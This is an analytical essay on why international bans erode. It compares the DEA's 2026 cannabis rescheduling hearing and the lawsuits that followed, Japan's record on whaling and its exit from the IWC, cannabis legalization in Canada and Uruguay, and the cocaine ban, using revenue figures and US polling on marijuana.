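The hearing on reclassifying all cannabis opened on 29 June 2026 before Derek Julius, the DEA's chief administrative law judge. The DEA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) page has transcripts for eleven days of testimony. The government argued for the change, and almost all the outside participants the agency admitted opposed it. The agency turned down groups in favour, including NORML, which campaigns for legalization and describes its exclusion in *Judge Temporarily Stays Marijuana Rescheduling Proceedings* (2026).

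Its closing brief in August was 50 pages long and asked Julius to "expeditiously recommend" Schedule III. According to *Marijuana Rescheduling* (Hasse, 2026), the brief attacked the credibility of nearly every opposing witness. It mentioned the DEA's own pharmacologist once, while the opponents' brief cited her 25 times, which suggests her evidence helped the opponents more.

On 29 September Julius halted the proceedings at the request of three opponents, who wanted him to consider a new report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a federal watchdog, on gaps in how agencies schedule drugs. Hasse (2026) notes in *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* that the report contains no finding about cannabis. The GAO found that the DEA had agreed with the health department in all 84 cases that reached a final decision. In October Julius refused to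 reopen the hearing but allowed further briefs, according to NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026).

The parties had filed those briefs by 6 November (Angell 2026, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*). As of early December, Julius is not known to have made a recommendation. Whatever he recommends, the DEA's leadership makes the final decision, and the losing side can then go to court.

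On 28 May an addiction clinic in Illinois, two doctors, an advocacy group and a pharmaceutical company asked the federal appeals court in Washington to suspend and then cancel the April order. Their main argument is that Congress created section 811(d)(1) only to make sure that American controls are strict enough for the treaty. They rely on a 1977 decision by the same court, which they read as ruling out any schedule below II for cannabis. Under the order's interpretation, that decision requires only that the health department give its view first when more than one schedule would satisfy the treaty.

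The government also has a precedent. In 2018 the DEA used the same section to put approved medicines containing cannabidiol, with almost no THC, in Schedule V, the loosest. Unlike state-licensed cannabis, however, those medicines had passed the FDA's tests. The section's wording is also a problem for the government. It calls for the schedule "most appropriate" for meeting the treaty's requirements, and cannabis in Schedule I already met them on paper. Blanche had to write special rules to make Schedule III meet them, which makes it harder to call that schedule "most appropriate".

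The challengers also accuse the government of breaking the treaty it invoked, the Single Convention. They cite the missing prescriptions and a State Department view that Schedule III would meet "most—but not all" of the treaty's obligations. They are therefore asking an American court to enforce the treaty against a loosening of the cannabis ban, which no foreign government has tried to do in The Hague.

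The pharmaceutical company, MMJ, says it spent millions following the federal rules for developing a cannabis medicine, and that the order gives an easier route to competitors who ignored those rules. Tolerating a breach for years and then regularizing it leaves the businesses that obeyed the ban behind those that broke it.

Companies that the order was meant to help have sued too. In November medical cannabis businesses went to federal court over the conditions that the DEA attached to the new status, and by 24 November the agency was contesting their claims (Angell 2026, *DEA pushes back on cannabis biz lawsuits over rescheduling rules*).

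### Attempts to restore the ban

In November 2026, opponents of legalization in Massachusetts asked voters to repeal it. Question 8 would have ended the state's licensed recreational market and the right to grow cannabis at home, both of which voters had approved in 2016. According to NORML's *Massachusetts Overwhelmingly Rejects Marijuana Legalization Repeal Measure* (2026), it lost by 75.6% to 24.4%, and this was the first time voters anywhere could reconsider legalization at the ballot box. Repeal won a much smaller share of the vote than the opposition to legalization had in 2016, which was about 46%.

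NORML has an interest in calling the Massachusetts vote a verdict on prohibition, and one state with an established industry is weak evidence about the country as a whole. Voters may also dislike repeal in general. On the same day, they voted to keep a state gun law (Smith 2026, *Mass. just tackled 9 ballot questions*). Still, a margin of three to one leaves little doubt that Massachusetts voters wanted to keep cannabis legal.

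Voters in Idaho, which has legalized neither medical nor recreational cannabis, rejected a measure that would have stopped citizens from legalizing the drug by ballot initiative, the route that California, Colorado and Washington had taken. Idaho's ban remains in place, but citizens can still try to change it by initiative.

Courts and Congress have had more success than the repeal campaigns in reversing legalization. South Dakota's voters legalized recreational cannabis in 2020, but the state's supreme court struck the measure down a year later because it covered more than one subject, and voters then rejected two new attempts. Congress removed hemp from the drug law in 2018, but its definition of hemp limited only one form of THC, and manufacturers used the gap to sell intoxicating products in states without legal cannabis. In November 2025 Congress narrowed the definition to limit total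 THC, a change due to take effect on 12 November 2026.

Congress cannot order the states to ban cannabis, but it can also press them by attaching conditions to federal money, which the Supreme Court allows. In 1984 Congress used highway funds this way to push the states towards a drinking age of 21. A bill in the 2023–2024 Congress would have withheld some federal funds from states where people may lawfully buy cannabis for recreation, but it did not pass.

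## How much money explains

Money can keep a policy in place, as federal highway funds did for the American drinking age. People more often cite it to explain why policies fail. They argue that a ban on something profitable eventually fails because somebody always has a reason to break it and the means to get the law changed. Cannabis seems to fit this explanation, since it now supports a large legal industry in North America. Whaling does not, because Japan left the IWC for the sake of an industry that loses money.

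### Gains, penalties and membership

The claim needs a comparison, because no profit is large or small in itself. In its simplest form, a state defects from a ban when

*G* > *p* × *C* + *M*

*G* is what the government and the people whose support it needs expect to gain from allowing the activity, beyond what they already get while the ban stands. *C* is the cost of a penalty that other states might impose and *p* is the chance that they will, so *p* × *C* is the expected penalty. *M* is the value the state places on whatever part of its membership it would lose or damage. Under the drug treaties, that includes access to controlled medicines, help from foreign police and a reputation for keeping promises. *M* also depends on whether the state leaves the treaty or breaks it while remaining a member. Japan gave up its vote in the IWC when it left, but Canada broke the drug treaties and kept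 its seat on the Commission on Narcotic Drugs.

If *G* can include pride, votes or moral conviction, the inequality holds for every state that ever defected and so explains nothing. It tests the claim about money only if *G* is a sum of money. In that case, bans should erode where profits are large and hold where they are small, unless differences in penalties offset the differences in profit.

Friedheim (1996), in *Moderation in the Pursuit of Justice*, applied this kind of account to Japan's record in the IWC. He warned that rational choice alone cannot explain the outcome of many important negotiations, and also considered Japanese culture and the constraints of a political system dominated by bureaucrats. After the IWC created a whale sanctuary in the Southern Ocean in May 1994, he saw three choices for Japan: keep negotiating, try to restore whaling outside the IWC, or accept defeat.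 Japan kept negotiating for another 24 years, which the profits of whaling don't easily explain. But ten years before the sanctuary vote, Japan had faced a choice that money nearly settled.

### Fish against whales, 1984

Japan's objection to the moratorium gave it a legal right to go on whaling, but the United States controlled access to fish that Japan wanted more. Japanese boats caught a great deal of fish within 200 miles of the American coast, under yearly allocations from the American government. Under a 1979 law, the Packwood-Magnuson Amendment, a country whose whaling undermined the IWC's conservation measures lost half its allocation, and lost the rest if it had not changed course within a year.

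Miyaoka (2002), in *Counterproductive Pressure on Japan's Scientific Whaling*, reports that the fish were worth 130 billion yen and supported 12,000 jobs, while whaling brought in 11 billion yen and employed 1,300 people. The Christian Science Monitor's *US, Japan disagree over terms of new whaling agreement*, written during the dispute, values the fish at $500 million and the whaling business at $54 million. In both sources, the fish were worth about ten times as much as whaling.

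Leaving *M* aside, whaling was worth keeping only if the chance of losing the whole fishery was below about 8% (11 divided by 130). For the first cut of one half, the threshold was about 17%. The percentages are rough because they use sales rather than profits, but the gap is wide enough that better figures would probably not change the conclusion.

The threat was also believable. In October 1984 American officials announced the last part of that year's allocation at about a quarter of the amount they had apparently planned, according to Yasuhiro Sanada, a researcher at Waseda University who translated the letters that ended the dispute. He writes that a coastal whaling company, Nitto Hogei, lost patience with the talks and sent out its boats to hunt sperm whales, but Japanese fishing firms that worked in American waters pressured the company until the boats turned back. The American law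 had given Japan's fishing industry a reason to police its whaling industry, which was about a tenth of the size.

The United States and Japan exchanged letters on 13 November 1984. Japan could take 400 sperm whales in each of two seasons without US sanctions if it dropped its objection to an earlier ban on hunting them. If it also withdrew its objection to the moratorium by April 1985, it could continue limited commercial whaling until 1988. Senator Bob Packwood, who had sponsored the sanctions law, called this the best deal the United States could get, according to the State Department's *Night Note to President Reagan*. Japan insisted publicly that it had agreed only to the part about sperm whales, but its cabinet approved the full withdrawal on 5 April 1985.

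Environmental groups had meanwhile sued the American government, arguing that the law made sanctions compulsory. Japan held back its formal withdrawal until it knew whether Washington could keep its side of the bargain. On 30 June 1986 the US Supreme Court ruled that the law did not oblige the commerce secretary to act against Japan (Environmental Law Reporter's *Japan Whaling Ass'n v. American Cetacean Soc'y* (1986)), and Japan gave formal notice that summer. Japan had a reason to agree because officials could withhold the penalty, a power the groups had sued to remove.

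### A penalty that ran out

American fishermen were pressing for exclusive use of their coastal waters, and the US government gave in to them regardless of what Japan did about whaling. Japan's fishing allocation in those waters fell from 1,158,000 tonnes in 1984 to 104,000 in 1987, and to zero in 1988. At the 1984 value per tonne, the 1987 allocation would have been worth about 12 billion yen, roughly what whaling had earned. Japan had given up a legal right it could not recover to protect fishing income that almost disappeared within three years.

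Hiroya Sano, who led the Fisheries Agency during the talks, later said he felt some shame about the withdrawal. He said Japan could have kept its objection, paid its whalers to stay in port and sent them out again once the fish quota was gone, but that he had lacked the ability to pursue that course. Sanada thinks Japan might then have stayed in the IWC and hunted under its objection, as Norway does. He adds that this is easy to see in hindsight and that officials had to decide quickly with limited information. Still, the American plan to favor domestic boats was already known, and losing a fish quota is a smaller penalty when the quota is already disappearing.

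The United States found this out when Japan started research whaling. In January 1988 the commerce secretary threatened to use the same law again. On 6 April President Reagan cut Japan's allocation by 100% and described this as the strongest sanction the law allowed (Reagan Library (1988)). But the allocation was already zero, and Sumi (1989), in *The "Whale War" Between Japan and the United States*, called the sanctions "purely symbolic". Sumi, a Japanese professor of international law, defended his country's whaling, but the Los Angeles Times had also called the first cut, in February, "largely symbolic" (*The World* (1988)).

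A second law, the Pelly Amendment, allowed the president to ban imports of Japanese fish. Commerce secretaries opened the way to such a ban in 1988, 1995 and 2000, but no president had imposed one by the time Miyaoka wrote. One reason he gives is that American companies sold a lot of fish to Japan and feared retaliation. In 1988 they depended on the Japanese market more than Japanese exporters depended on the American one. Another is that a trade panel ruled in 1991 against an American ban on Mexican tuna, a ban meant to protect dolphins, which made similar bans harder to defend.

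The expected penalty for research whaling was therefore close to zero. The inequality correctly predicts that Japan would feel free to start, but it does not explain why Japan wanted to. Meat sales covered only 1.3 billion yen of the 1.7 billion yen cost of the first Antarctic research season. A government subsidy of 350 million yen and public donations made up the rest.

### Paying to whale

Japan's research whaling lost money for thirty years. Common Dreams (2013) reports a campaigners' estimate that the Japanese government spent at least 30 billion yen on whaling between 1987 and 2012, including 2.28 billion from 2011 tsunami recovery funds. Norway's hunt also needed aid, according to a WWF study reported in the Taipei Times (2009), which counted nearly $20 million in direct and indirect support since 1993. These groups oppose whaling, but Japanese critics of the policy have reached similar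 conclusions. Atsushi Ishii of Tohoku University told World Politics Review (*International and Domestic Opinion Turning Against Japanese Whaling*) that the Antarctic hunt could not make a profit without subsidies of $5 million a year and interest-free loans of $20 million to $30 million.

Leaving the IWC did not change this. For fiscal 2019, the year of the exit, Komatsu compared 5.7 billion yen in whaling subsidies with revenue of no more than about 1 billion. The revenue figure was a forecast based on a catch limit that covered only half a year. DW's *Is Japan's whaling industry going under?* (2022) allows a better estimate for 2020, when the industry sold 2,000 tonnes of meat at an average of 1,100 yen a kilogram, or about 2.2 billion yen. It needed 1,200 yen a kilogram to break even, so it lost around 200 million yen.

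That loss is much smaller than the subsidy because the whaling budget pays for a lot besides hunting. The Fisheries Agency of Japan has requested 5.07 billion yen for fiscal 2027, almost the same as it received in each of the previous two years. The money covers non-lethal population surveys, work with friendly governments, checks for illegal meat, campaigns to persuade people to eat whale, and trials meant to make the hunt profitable. Komatsu's figures therefore overstate the cost of catching a whale, but they are a fair measure of what the whole policy costs taxpayers.

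Sales have not improved since. The fleet produced about 1,530 tonnes in 2025 against a target of 2,000, according to *Japan’s 2025 whaling season* by ORCA, a British whale charity. The Kangei Maru, which entered service in 2024, cost 7.5 billion yen, more than three years of sales at the 2020 level (ABC News, *Fresh fin whale meat is auctioned for the first time in decades*). Its owner, Kyodo Senpaku, also borrowed money to buy 2,500 tonnes of Icelandic whale meat in 2023, and most of it was still in storage two years later, according to the Animal Welfare Institute's *Will Japanese Protectionism Sink Icelandic Whaling?*. Kyodo Senpaku then stopped buying from Iceland, and the Icelandic company stayed in port in 2025, so the market did more that year to stop Iceland's hunt than the moratorium had.

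A loss-making business can still be worth a lot to the people who receive its subsidies, so they might have won the policy by lobbying. But the industry was small. Fortune (2018) put its workforce at fewer than 300 when Japan announced its exit, far below the thousand or so that Kolmaš counts. Miyaoka found the industry weak even in the 1990s, when Kyodo Senpaku was in debt and one of the big fishing companies that had founded it reportedly sold its shares. He concluded that the government was under no strong industrial pressure to continue. The whalers' supporters in the ruling party also had local voters and national pride to consider, besides the industry's finances.

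By 2018 Japan also had little to lose by leaving the International Whaling Commission. It had long since lost its fishing rights in American waters, and whaling only in its own waters reduced the risk of a lawsuit. Membership was also worth less to Japan because its government had concluded that it could never win a vote to lift the moratorium. When a state loses so little by leaving a ban, a modest political reward at home is enough reason to leave, even without a profit.

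### What cannabis earns and what cocaine earns

Cannabis is the best case for the theory, because the sums are large and appeared within about a decade. Americans bought $27 billion of legal cannabis in 2025, according to The Marijuana Herald's *Legal Cannabis Sales in U.S. Pass $2.3 Billion in December* (2026), which covers 22 states with recreational markets and four of the largest medical markets. Recreational sales alone brought the states more than $4.57 billion in tax that year, and have brought them $28.4 billion since the first shops opened in 2014, according to *States Surpass $28 Billion in Tax Revenue From Legal Adult-Use Cannabis Sales* (2026) by the Marijuana Policy Project, which campaigns for legalization.

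Canadian cannabis sales reached C$5.5 billion in the year to March 2025, according to Statistics Canada's *Canada’s cannabis business since legalization*. Federal and provincial governments earned C$2.5 billion from these sales, or 45% of what customers spent.

| Trade | Yearly sales | Public money | The ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cannabis, United States | $27 billion (2025) | $4.57 billion in state tax, recreational sales only | 24 states have legalized recreational use |
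| Legal cannabis, Canada | C$5.5 billion (2024/25) | C$2.5 billion in government income | Open breach since 2018 |
| Whale meat, Japan | About 2.2 billion yen, or $20 million (2020) | About 5 billion yen a year in spending | Withdrawal in 2019 |
| Illegal cocaine, worldwide | About $85 billion (2009) | No tax, large policing costs | Intact |

The cocaine figure is an old estimate by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, and production has grown a great deal since. Even so, it is several times the value of legal cannabis sales in North America. If profit alone eroded bans, the cocaine ban should have eroded first, but few governments propose to legalize the drug. Whaling has by far the smallest sales, yet it is the only case in the table where a state left the treaty altogether.

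Cannabis revenue is also useful to governments but too small to rescue a budget. California, the most populous state, expects $648 million from its cannabis tax in 2025–26 (Legislative Analyst's Office), equal to about 0.3% of its general fund of more than $200 billion. In a single year, Canadian governments earned C$2.5 billion from cannabis and C$13.1 billion from alcohol, according to Statistics Canada's *Control and sale of alcoholic beverages and cannabis* (2026).

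Tax revenues also explain little about who legalized cannabis and when. When Colorado and Washington voted in 2012, no government had collected a recreational cannabis tax, so campaigners could offer only forecasts. Uruguay banned advertising and sales to tourists, which would be odd choices in a law designed to raise revenue. Canada's federal government projected C$690 million in cannabis revenue for itself over the first five years and collected about C$567 million, according to Sechat's trade report *Canada Collects Over 5.4 Billion in Taxes from Cannabis Revenue*. A forecast of less than C$140 million a year can hardly have decided the question for a national government.

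Every American state could also raise tax money by legalizing cannabis, but 26 have not done so. Revenue alone can't easily explain why Colorado has legalized it and Idaho hasn't. Differences in political outlook seem a more promising explanation, along with the rules on ballot initiatives, which let voters in some states bypass their legislators.

Industry money has a mixed record at the ballot box. In Ohio in 2015, investors paid for a legalization measure that would have reserved commercial growing for ten sites they controlled, and voters rejected it by nearly two to one. In 2023, they approved a measure without that monopoly. In Florida in 2024, a medical cannabis company spent well over $100 million on a campaign to open the recreational market. The measure won about 56% of the vote but needed 60%. Two campaigns are weak evidence about fifty states, but they show that a ballot measure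 can fail even with a rich industry's funding.

### Legal profits and illegal profits

The difference between cannabis and cocaine has much to do with who would gain from a change in the law. Cocaine traffickers can charge high prices because the drug is illegal, and legalization would expose them to cheaper competition from lawful companies. They have little reason to want the law changed, and they could not openly campaign for it if they did. They spend their money on smuggling and bribing officials, which weakens compliance, sometimes badly, but does not change the ban's text or membership.

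A legal business can hire lobbyists, go to court and bring its employees to a public meeting. Bolivia's coca growers were closer to that position than the cocaine traffickers who bought part of their crop. The growers had a partly legal market, a union and eventually a president who took their case to the United Nations.

Once a legal cannabis market opens, it provides income to people who can defend it. Canada had 3,295 cannabis retailers with employees at the end of 2025, and just over half were small shops with one to four workers, so a plan to close them would upset shopkeepers in many towns. The provinces receive 75% of the excise duty (Play 103.7). In Colorado, where customers spent more than $1 billion on cannabis in 2025, Governor Jared Polis praised the state's "world-class marijuana industry" for paying for school construction (Washington Examiner's *Colorado marijuana sales hit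 $1B as Trump shifts policy* (2025)). Campaigners now cite these revenues to argue for legalization in states that still ban cannabis, where they see "enormous untapped resources" (Marijuana Policy Project (2026)).

None of this proves that the money protects the markets, since politicians may praise an industry that voters already like. But this role for money is more believable than the one usually claimed, because legal revenue comes too late to explain the first legalizations, though it can make them harder to reverse.

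American federalism also separates the gains from the penalties. Colorado collects the tax, but the United States is the party to the drug treaties, so any penalty for the breach would fall on the whole country. A state government can therefore ignore *p* × *C* and *M* almost entirely. Canada's provinces are in a similar position with their share of the duty, although there the national government chose to breach the treaties.

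### The cost to Uruguay's pharmacies

Other governments imposed no sanctions on Uruguay, but banks threatened to close the accounts of its cannabis pharmacies, a penalty that no treaty body had ordered. John Walsh explained why to the Canadian Senate, in testimony reproduced in UNGASS on Drugs' *Hearing on Bill C-45 as it relates to Canada’s international obligations* (2018). Uruguayan banks depend on large American banks for their international business. The American banks feared breaking the USA PATRIOT Act, a 2001 security law with strict rules against money laundering, which Walsh said bars them from serving accounts that involve cannabis. For the same reason, they avoided most cannabis businesses in the United States.

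Some pharmacies kept selling cannabis for cash, and others that had considered joining decided not to. The banking pressure fell on pharmacists, for whom cannabis was a sideline and a bank account was essential. They had no say in whether Uruguay complied with the treaty. The pressure slowed the supply of legal cannabis but did not persuade the government to repeal the law. People who grew cannabis at home did not need a bank account to do so.

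Walsh expected Canada to escape the problem because it has about ten times Uruguay's population and thirty times its economy. Its banks had experience with medical cannabis and stood to earn far more from the new market, and by April 2018 some of the large ones were already preparing to take part. This kind of penalty hurts small countries most, because they rely on foreign banks and have only a small market to offer. Japan had a large economy in 1984 but still gave way, because the United States threatened an industry worth ten times as much as whaling.

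## Changing public opinion and the loss of moral authority

American voters first legalized recreational cannabis before any state had collected a tax on it, so changing public opinion is a more likely cause than money. A ban has moral authority when people believe the activity is wrong and governments that allow it feel obliged to explain themselves. Polls measure the belief fairly well but predict what governments do less well. Uruguay's leaders legalized cannabis while most voters opposed it, and Japan's leaders left the IWC over whale meat, which few Japanese people eat.

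### Marijuana in the polls, 1969 to 2025

In October 1969 the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether the use of marijuana should be made legal, and 12% said yes. It has repeated the question ever since. Pew Research Center's *U.S. public opinion about legalizing marijuana, 1969-2025* collects the answers, some of which are below.

| Year | Legal (%) | Illegal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 12 | 84 |
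| 1977 | 28 | 66 |
| 1985 | 23 | 73 |
| 1995 | 25 | 73 |
| 2000 | 31 | 64 |
| 2009 | 44 | 54 |
| 2012 | 48 | 50 |
| 2013 | 58 | 39 |
| 2014 | 51 | 47 |
| 2023 | 70 | 29 |
| 2024 | 68 | 31 |
| 2025 | 64 | 33 |

American support for legalizing cannabis more than doubled by 1977, stayed near a quarter for almost twenty years, and then rose 45 points between 1995 and 2023. States began changing their laws before most Americans supported legalization. Californians approved medical cannabis in 1996, when only about a quarter of Americans wanted full legalization. In late November 2012, three weeks after Colorado and Washington voted for legal sales, Gallup found that opponents still led by 50% to 48%. Campaigners did not need a national majority because each state could act alone.

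Single poll results deserve some caution. Support for legalization seems to have jumped ten points in 2013 and dropped seven the next year, but opinion probably didn't change that much so quickly. Gallup (2023) also asked only half its sample the question in several polls between 2000 and 2010, which makes those figures less precise. After 2020 Gallup shortened "made legal" to "legal" in the question, but support was 68% both before and after the change.

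American support for legalizing cannabis fell from a record 70% in 2023 to 64% in October 2025. In 2023 Gallup had expected support to "only expand in the years ahead" because young adults were so strongly in favor. Gallup's *Americans Much More Positive About Progress on Drugs* traces the fall to Republicans, whose support dropped 13 points in a year, while 85% of Democrats and 66% of independents remained in favor.

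A drop of four points could be noise in one poll, but other pollsters found the same decline among Republicans. According to Good Authority's *Republicans are turning against legal marijuana* (2026), Republican support fell from 46% in 2022 to 35% in April 2026 in YouGov's surveys, and from 48% to 39% in Civiqs's. Civiqs found the steepest fall among Republicans under 35, where supporters' lead over opponents shrank from 35 points in the spring of 2022 to 2 points by early 2026. Morning Consult (2025) found that support among registered voters fell from 64% to 57% in five years, mostly because women's support fell by ten points. These findings are compatible, since one divides people by party and the other by sex.

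The cause of the dip is unclear. Republican support for same-sex marriage followed nearly the same path, falling from 55% in 2022 to 41% in 2025, so a wider conservative turn is a likelier explanation than bad experiences with legal cannabis. Dionne and Galston, writing for the Brookings Institution after the 2012 votes, doubted that opinion on marijuana would track opinion on marriage, but among Republicans the two have risen and fallen together.

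The dip in support for legalization has not restored the ban's authority. *U.S. Marijuana Smoking at Record High, Cigarettes at Low* (Brenan, 2026) reports that 17% of Americans say they smoke marijuana, which ties the record, while 11% smoke cigarettes. Even in the 2025 poll, only a third wanted marijuana to be illegal. In November 2026, Massachusetts voted three to one against closing the state's marijuana market.

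### Changed minds or new generations

Public opinion can change because older people die and younger people with other views take their place, or because people change their minds. The difference matters for a ban because generational turnover is slow and hard to undo, while people who have changed their minds can do so again.

By a rough calculation, generational turnover probably explains less than half of the rise in support for legalizing cannabis. About 4 million Americans turn 18 each year, or 1.5% of all adults. Even if these new adults were 40 points more favorable to legalization than the people they replaced, national support would rise by only about 0.6 points a year (0.015 × 40). Between 1995 and 2023 it rose by 1.6 points a year.

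Sociologists have reached the same conclusion with better data. Philip Schwadel and Christopher Ellison analyzed the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, from 1973 to 2014 with a technique that separates differences between birth cohorts from changes over time. *Changing minds* (Lee 2017) reports that Schwadel found no generational effect. Any such technique needs an assumption from outside the data, because age always equals survey year minus birth year, and statistics alone cannot fully separate the three. But the rise was probably too fast for generational change to explain it, even under a different assumption.

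Support for legalizing cannabis rose in both American parties, but it rose more among Democrats. From the 1970s to the 1990s, about a fifth of Republicans and a quarter of Democrats favored legalization. By 2014, about 40% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats did. Black Americans were more favorable than white Americans in the 1970s, but by 2014 white Americans were more favorable.

Felson, Adamczyk and Thomas (2019), in *How and Why Have Attitudes about Cannabis Legalization Changed so Much?*, also found that most of the change took place within generations, and then tested possible causes. In The Conversation, they wrote that marijuana use rose only from about 10% of adults in 2002 to 13.5% in 2015, which they thought too little to change national opinion much. This may underestimate the effect of use, since YouGov found in 2026 that people who merely know a user are also more likely to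 favor legalization. But users may be more likely to reveal their use to people who already support legalization.

Support for legalizing cannabis did not grow faster in states that had legalized it or in neighboring states. The share of Americans without a religion grew by about 7 points between 2007 and 2014, which explains a small part of the rise in support. Americans also came to see the courts as too harsh at about the same time as they grew more supportive of legalization, and Felson and his colleagues could not tell which change came first.

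They give the most weight to news coverage. Searching *New York Times* articles from 1983 to 2015, they found that most stories about marijuana in the 1980s concerned trafficking and abuse, often alongside cocaine and heroin. In the 1990s the share that discussed medical uses rose sharply, just before support for legalization began to rise. The timing supports their explanation, but the evidence covers only one newspaper and one turning point, and anything else that started in the early 1990s would fit equally well. For example, AIDS patients were campaigning for medical marijuana in those years, and their campaign could have changed both the coverage and public opinion.

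### Medicine as a path to acceptance

UNODC, in its 2026 account of legalization as a continuum, adds that medical use seems to have made cannabis more acceptable even in places that have not legalized it. This can be reconciled with the finding that legalization did not sway neighboring states if the argument about patients reached the whole country through national news, because comparing neighboring states would then show no difference.

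Medical use probably changes public opinion in two stages. First it changes whom people picture as the typical user, from a teenager or an addict to someone in pain. Later it gives voters experience of a legal trade. In Bet On It's *Rojas on Marijuana Legalization*, the sociologist Fabio Rojas suggests that voters who see medical marijuana "happen without major hitches" become readier to support full legalization, and that politicians relax as voters do. This is plausible, but it is his interpretation and he has not tested it.

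Many people and governments have nevertheless kept medical marijuana separate from recreational marijuana. Pew Research Center (2026) found in January that 55% of Americans favored legal marijuana for both uses and 33% for medical use only. Thirty years after California's vote, a third of the public and sixteen states still draw the line where the Single Convention does. Jelsma and colleagues (2018) listed Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Jamaica, Mexico and Peru among the countries in Latin America and the Caribbean that were setting up medical systems. None of the six was on UNODC's list of places with a legal recreational supply at the end of 2025.

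Morphine is an older example. Hospitals have given it to patients for as long as the Single Convention has existed, and hardly anyone has concluded from this that shops should sell heroin.

American medical cannabis may be distinctive in how closely it resembled the trade that the law still forbade. Patients with a doctor's recommendation went to a shop and chose from much the same products that recreational customers would later buy. Opening the shops to every adult was then a small step, but there is no similarly small step from a hospital pharmacy to recreational sales. The evidence for this is thin, however, because the states with the loosest medical rules were often already the most liberal, and liberal voters could have produced both the medical rules and recreational legalization without one leading to the other.

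Research whaling was permitted and put meat on the Japanese market for thirty years, but it did not win over governments that opposed commercial whaling, because they believed the research was a pretext. By contrast, most Americans accepted that some patients needed cannabis, whatever they thought of particular shops.

### Uruguay's law came before its majority

In the American states, citizens mostly led on legalizing cannabis and politicians followed. In Uruguay, elected officials pushed the 2013 law through even though most Uruguayans opposed it. Jelsma and colleagues, who favor legalization, understate this opposition when they describe public support as "tepid". They add that acceptance grew gradually once the law was in operation, and by early 2018 they saw no great risk that a later government would reverse it. The centre-right coalition that took power in 2020 kept the system.

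Opinion may have followed the law because its caution left opponents few alarming scenes to point to. But attitudes to cannabis were also relaxing in many other countries in those years. The American finding that opinion moved no faster in states that had legalized is a reason to doubt that the law itself changed opinion much.

Public support was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for legalization. According to the Marijuana Policy Project, Civiqs found that supporters outnumbered opponents in every American state, yet 26 states have not legalized recreational use. Where citizens cannot put a law on the ballot, a majority has to work through legislators who may have other priorities. In Uruguay, this reliance on legislators helped legalization, because a parliamentary majority could act before the public supported it.

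### Approving of whaling without eating whale

In a 2019 poll on Japan's exit from the IWC, 53% of respondents called the decision "very good" or "rather good", and 37% opposed it. Demand for whale meat cannot explain this support, because annual production had dropped to about 1,000 tonnes, a small fraction of its level in the 1960s.

*Killing the Practice of Whale Hunting* (Burgess, 2016) argues that whaling became a national symbol, which Japanese people defend without wanting to eat whale. The tradition is partly recent. Some coastal towns have hunted whales for centuries, but in 1911 a crowd in Same, in northern Honshu, burned down a whaling station that used new industrial methods. Whale became an everyday food across the country only after 1946, when the American occupation authorities let the fleet go to the Antarctic to relieve hunger.

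According to Burgess, the Fisheries Agency then presented whaling, a shrinking industry, as a matter of culture, food security and sovereignty. Its critics had trouble being heard. When Greenpeace Japan publicized in 2012 that tsunami recovery money had gone to the whaling fleet, foreign newspapers ran the story but the big Japanese dailies barely covered it. That November, a Japanese group held a demonstration against whale and dolphin hunting in Tokyo's Shibuya district, apparently the first to be organized locally. Counter-demonstrators treated it as a foreign attack, although more than half of the marchers were Japanese.

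Japanese public support for whaling was broad but weak. In a 2012 poll, 27% backed whaling and 11% opposed it, leaving more than 60% without a firm view. An April 2014 poll put the figures at 45.5% and 23.6%. The polls asked different questions, including one in 2019 about leaving the IWC, so they do not form a trend. Someone who never thought about whales could approve of the exit because the government had stood up to foreigners, and because approving required no sacrifice.

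### Did shaming backfire?

Kolmaš, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, blames foreign campaigners for some of this support. He distinguishes "soft" shaming, such as diplomatic notes, criticism in international bodies and press articles, from "hard" shaming, such as obstructing ships and protesting in whaling towns. He argues that soft shaming made a real difference before the moratorium, but that the hard shaming campaigners turned to afterwards had no effect or made things worse.

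Greenpeace began interfering with Japan's Antarctic hunt in the first season of research whaling. The marine conservation group Sea Shepherd ran eleven campaigns between 2002 and 2017, using water jets, butyric acid and signal rockets against the whalers. Footage of the clashes let Japanese politicians present themselves as defenders of their sailors and culture. In this way, stigma meant to isolate a government can become a source of pride. Kolmaš thinks confrontation works especially badly in Japan, because new norms there tend to come from the state down and outsiders have little access to the process.

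Burgess agrees that outside pressure fed nationalism and suggests reducing that pressure, but the polls he cites do not fit this explanation very well. Support for whaling fell by 11.7 points between June 2013 and April 2014, even though the second poll came just after the International Court of Justice had ruled against Japan, a very public rebuke. If outside criticism reliably hardened opinion, support should have risen.

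Kolmaš's account of the earlier success has a problem too. He writes that Japan accepted the moratorium after weighing the value of whaling against its access to American fishing grounds. That was an economic threat, and a harsher one than Sea Shepherd's water jets. Burgess describes a similar case from 2015, when the world association of zoos and aquariums suspended its Japanese member over dolphins that fishermen had driven ashore at Taiji. Within a month the Japanese association told its aquariums to stop acquiring such dolphins, because its zoos would otherwise have lost the chance to borrow rare animals from abroad. In both cases Japan gave way when foreigners could take away something it wanted, whatever their tone.

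Burgess also explains that foreign pressure, which has worked on other issues, succeeds more easily when a strong group inside the country wants the same thing. Japan ratified the landmine ban in 1998, against American opposition, after Japanese organizations had taken up the cause. By contrast, Japan's anti-whaling movement was small, and parts of it did not want a total ban. WWF Japan was willing to accept sustainable commercial whaling, and the local group IKAN accepted small hunts from traditional whaling towns.

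Activists' hard tactics may have weakened Japan's legal case, an effect that polls do not capture. Japan told the International Court of Justice that sabotage by activists was one reason its fleet fell so far short of its targets, and those shortfalls counted against it in the judgment. Public anger did not decide Japan's exit, though Kolmaš says that popular feeling "significantly eased" the work of politicians such as Abe who already wanted to leave. He also describes a press that takes its line from the government. If he is right, the politicians created some of that feeling themselves.

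### Three theories of how norms erode

A ban's moral authority depends on a norm, a shared standard of proper behavior. Political scientists long paid more attention to how norms spread than to how they decay. Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argue in *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes* (2012) that a norm is in danger when some states break it and go unpunished, because others see that violation is safe and follow. How quickly the norm disappears depends on how precise it is and how stable its surroundings are.

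Cannabis fits fairly well with the idea that countries are more likely to break a ban after others have done so unpunished. Other governments did not sanction Uruguay for legalizing it, or Canada when it followed. Whaling does not fit, because Japan and Norway hunted for decades without a serious penalty and only Iceland joined them. A government that expects no punishment has less reason to obey a ban, but it must also want to do what the ban forbids.

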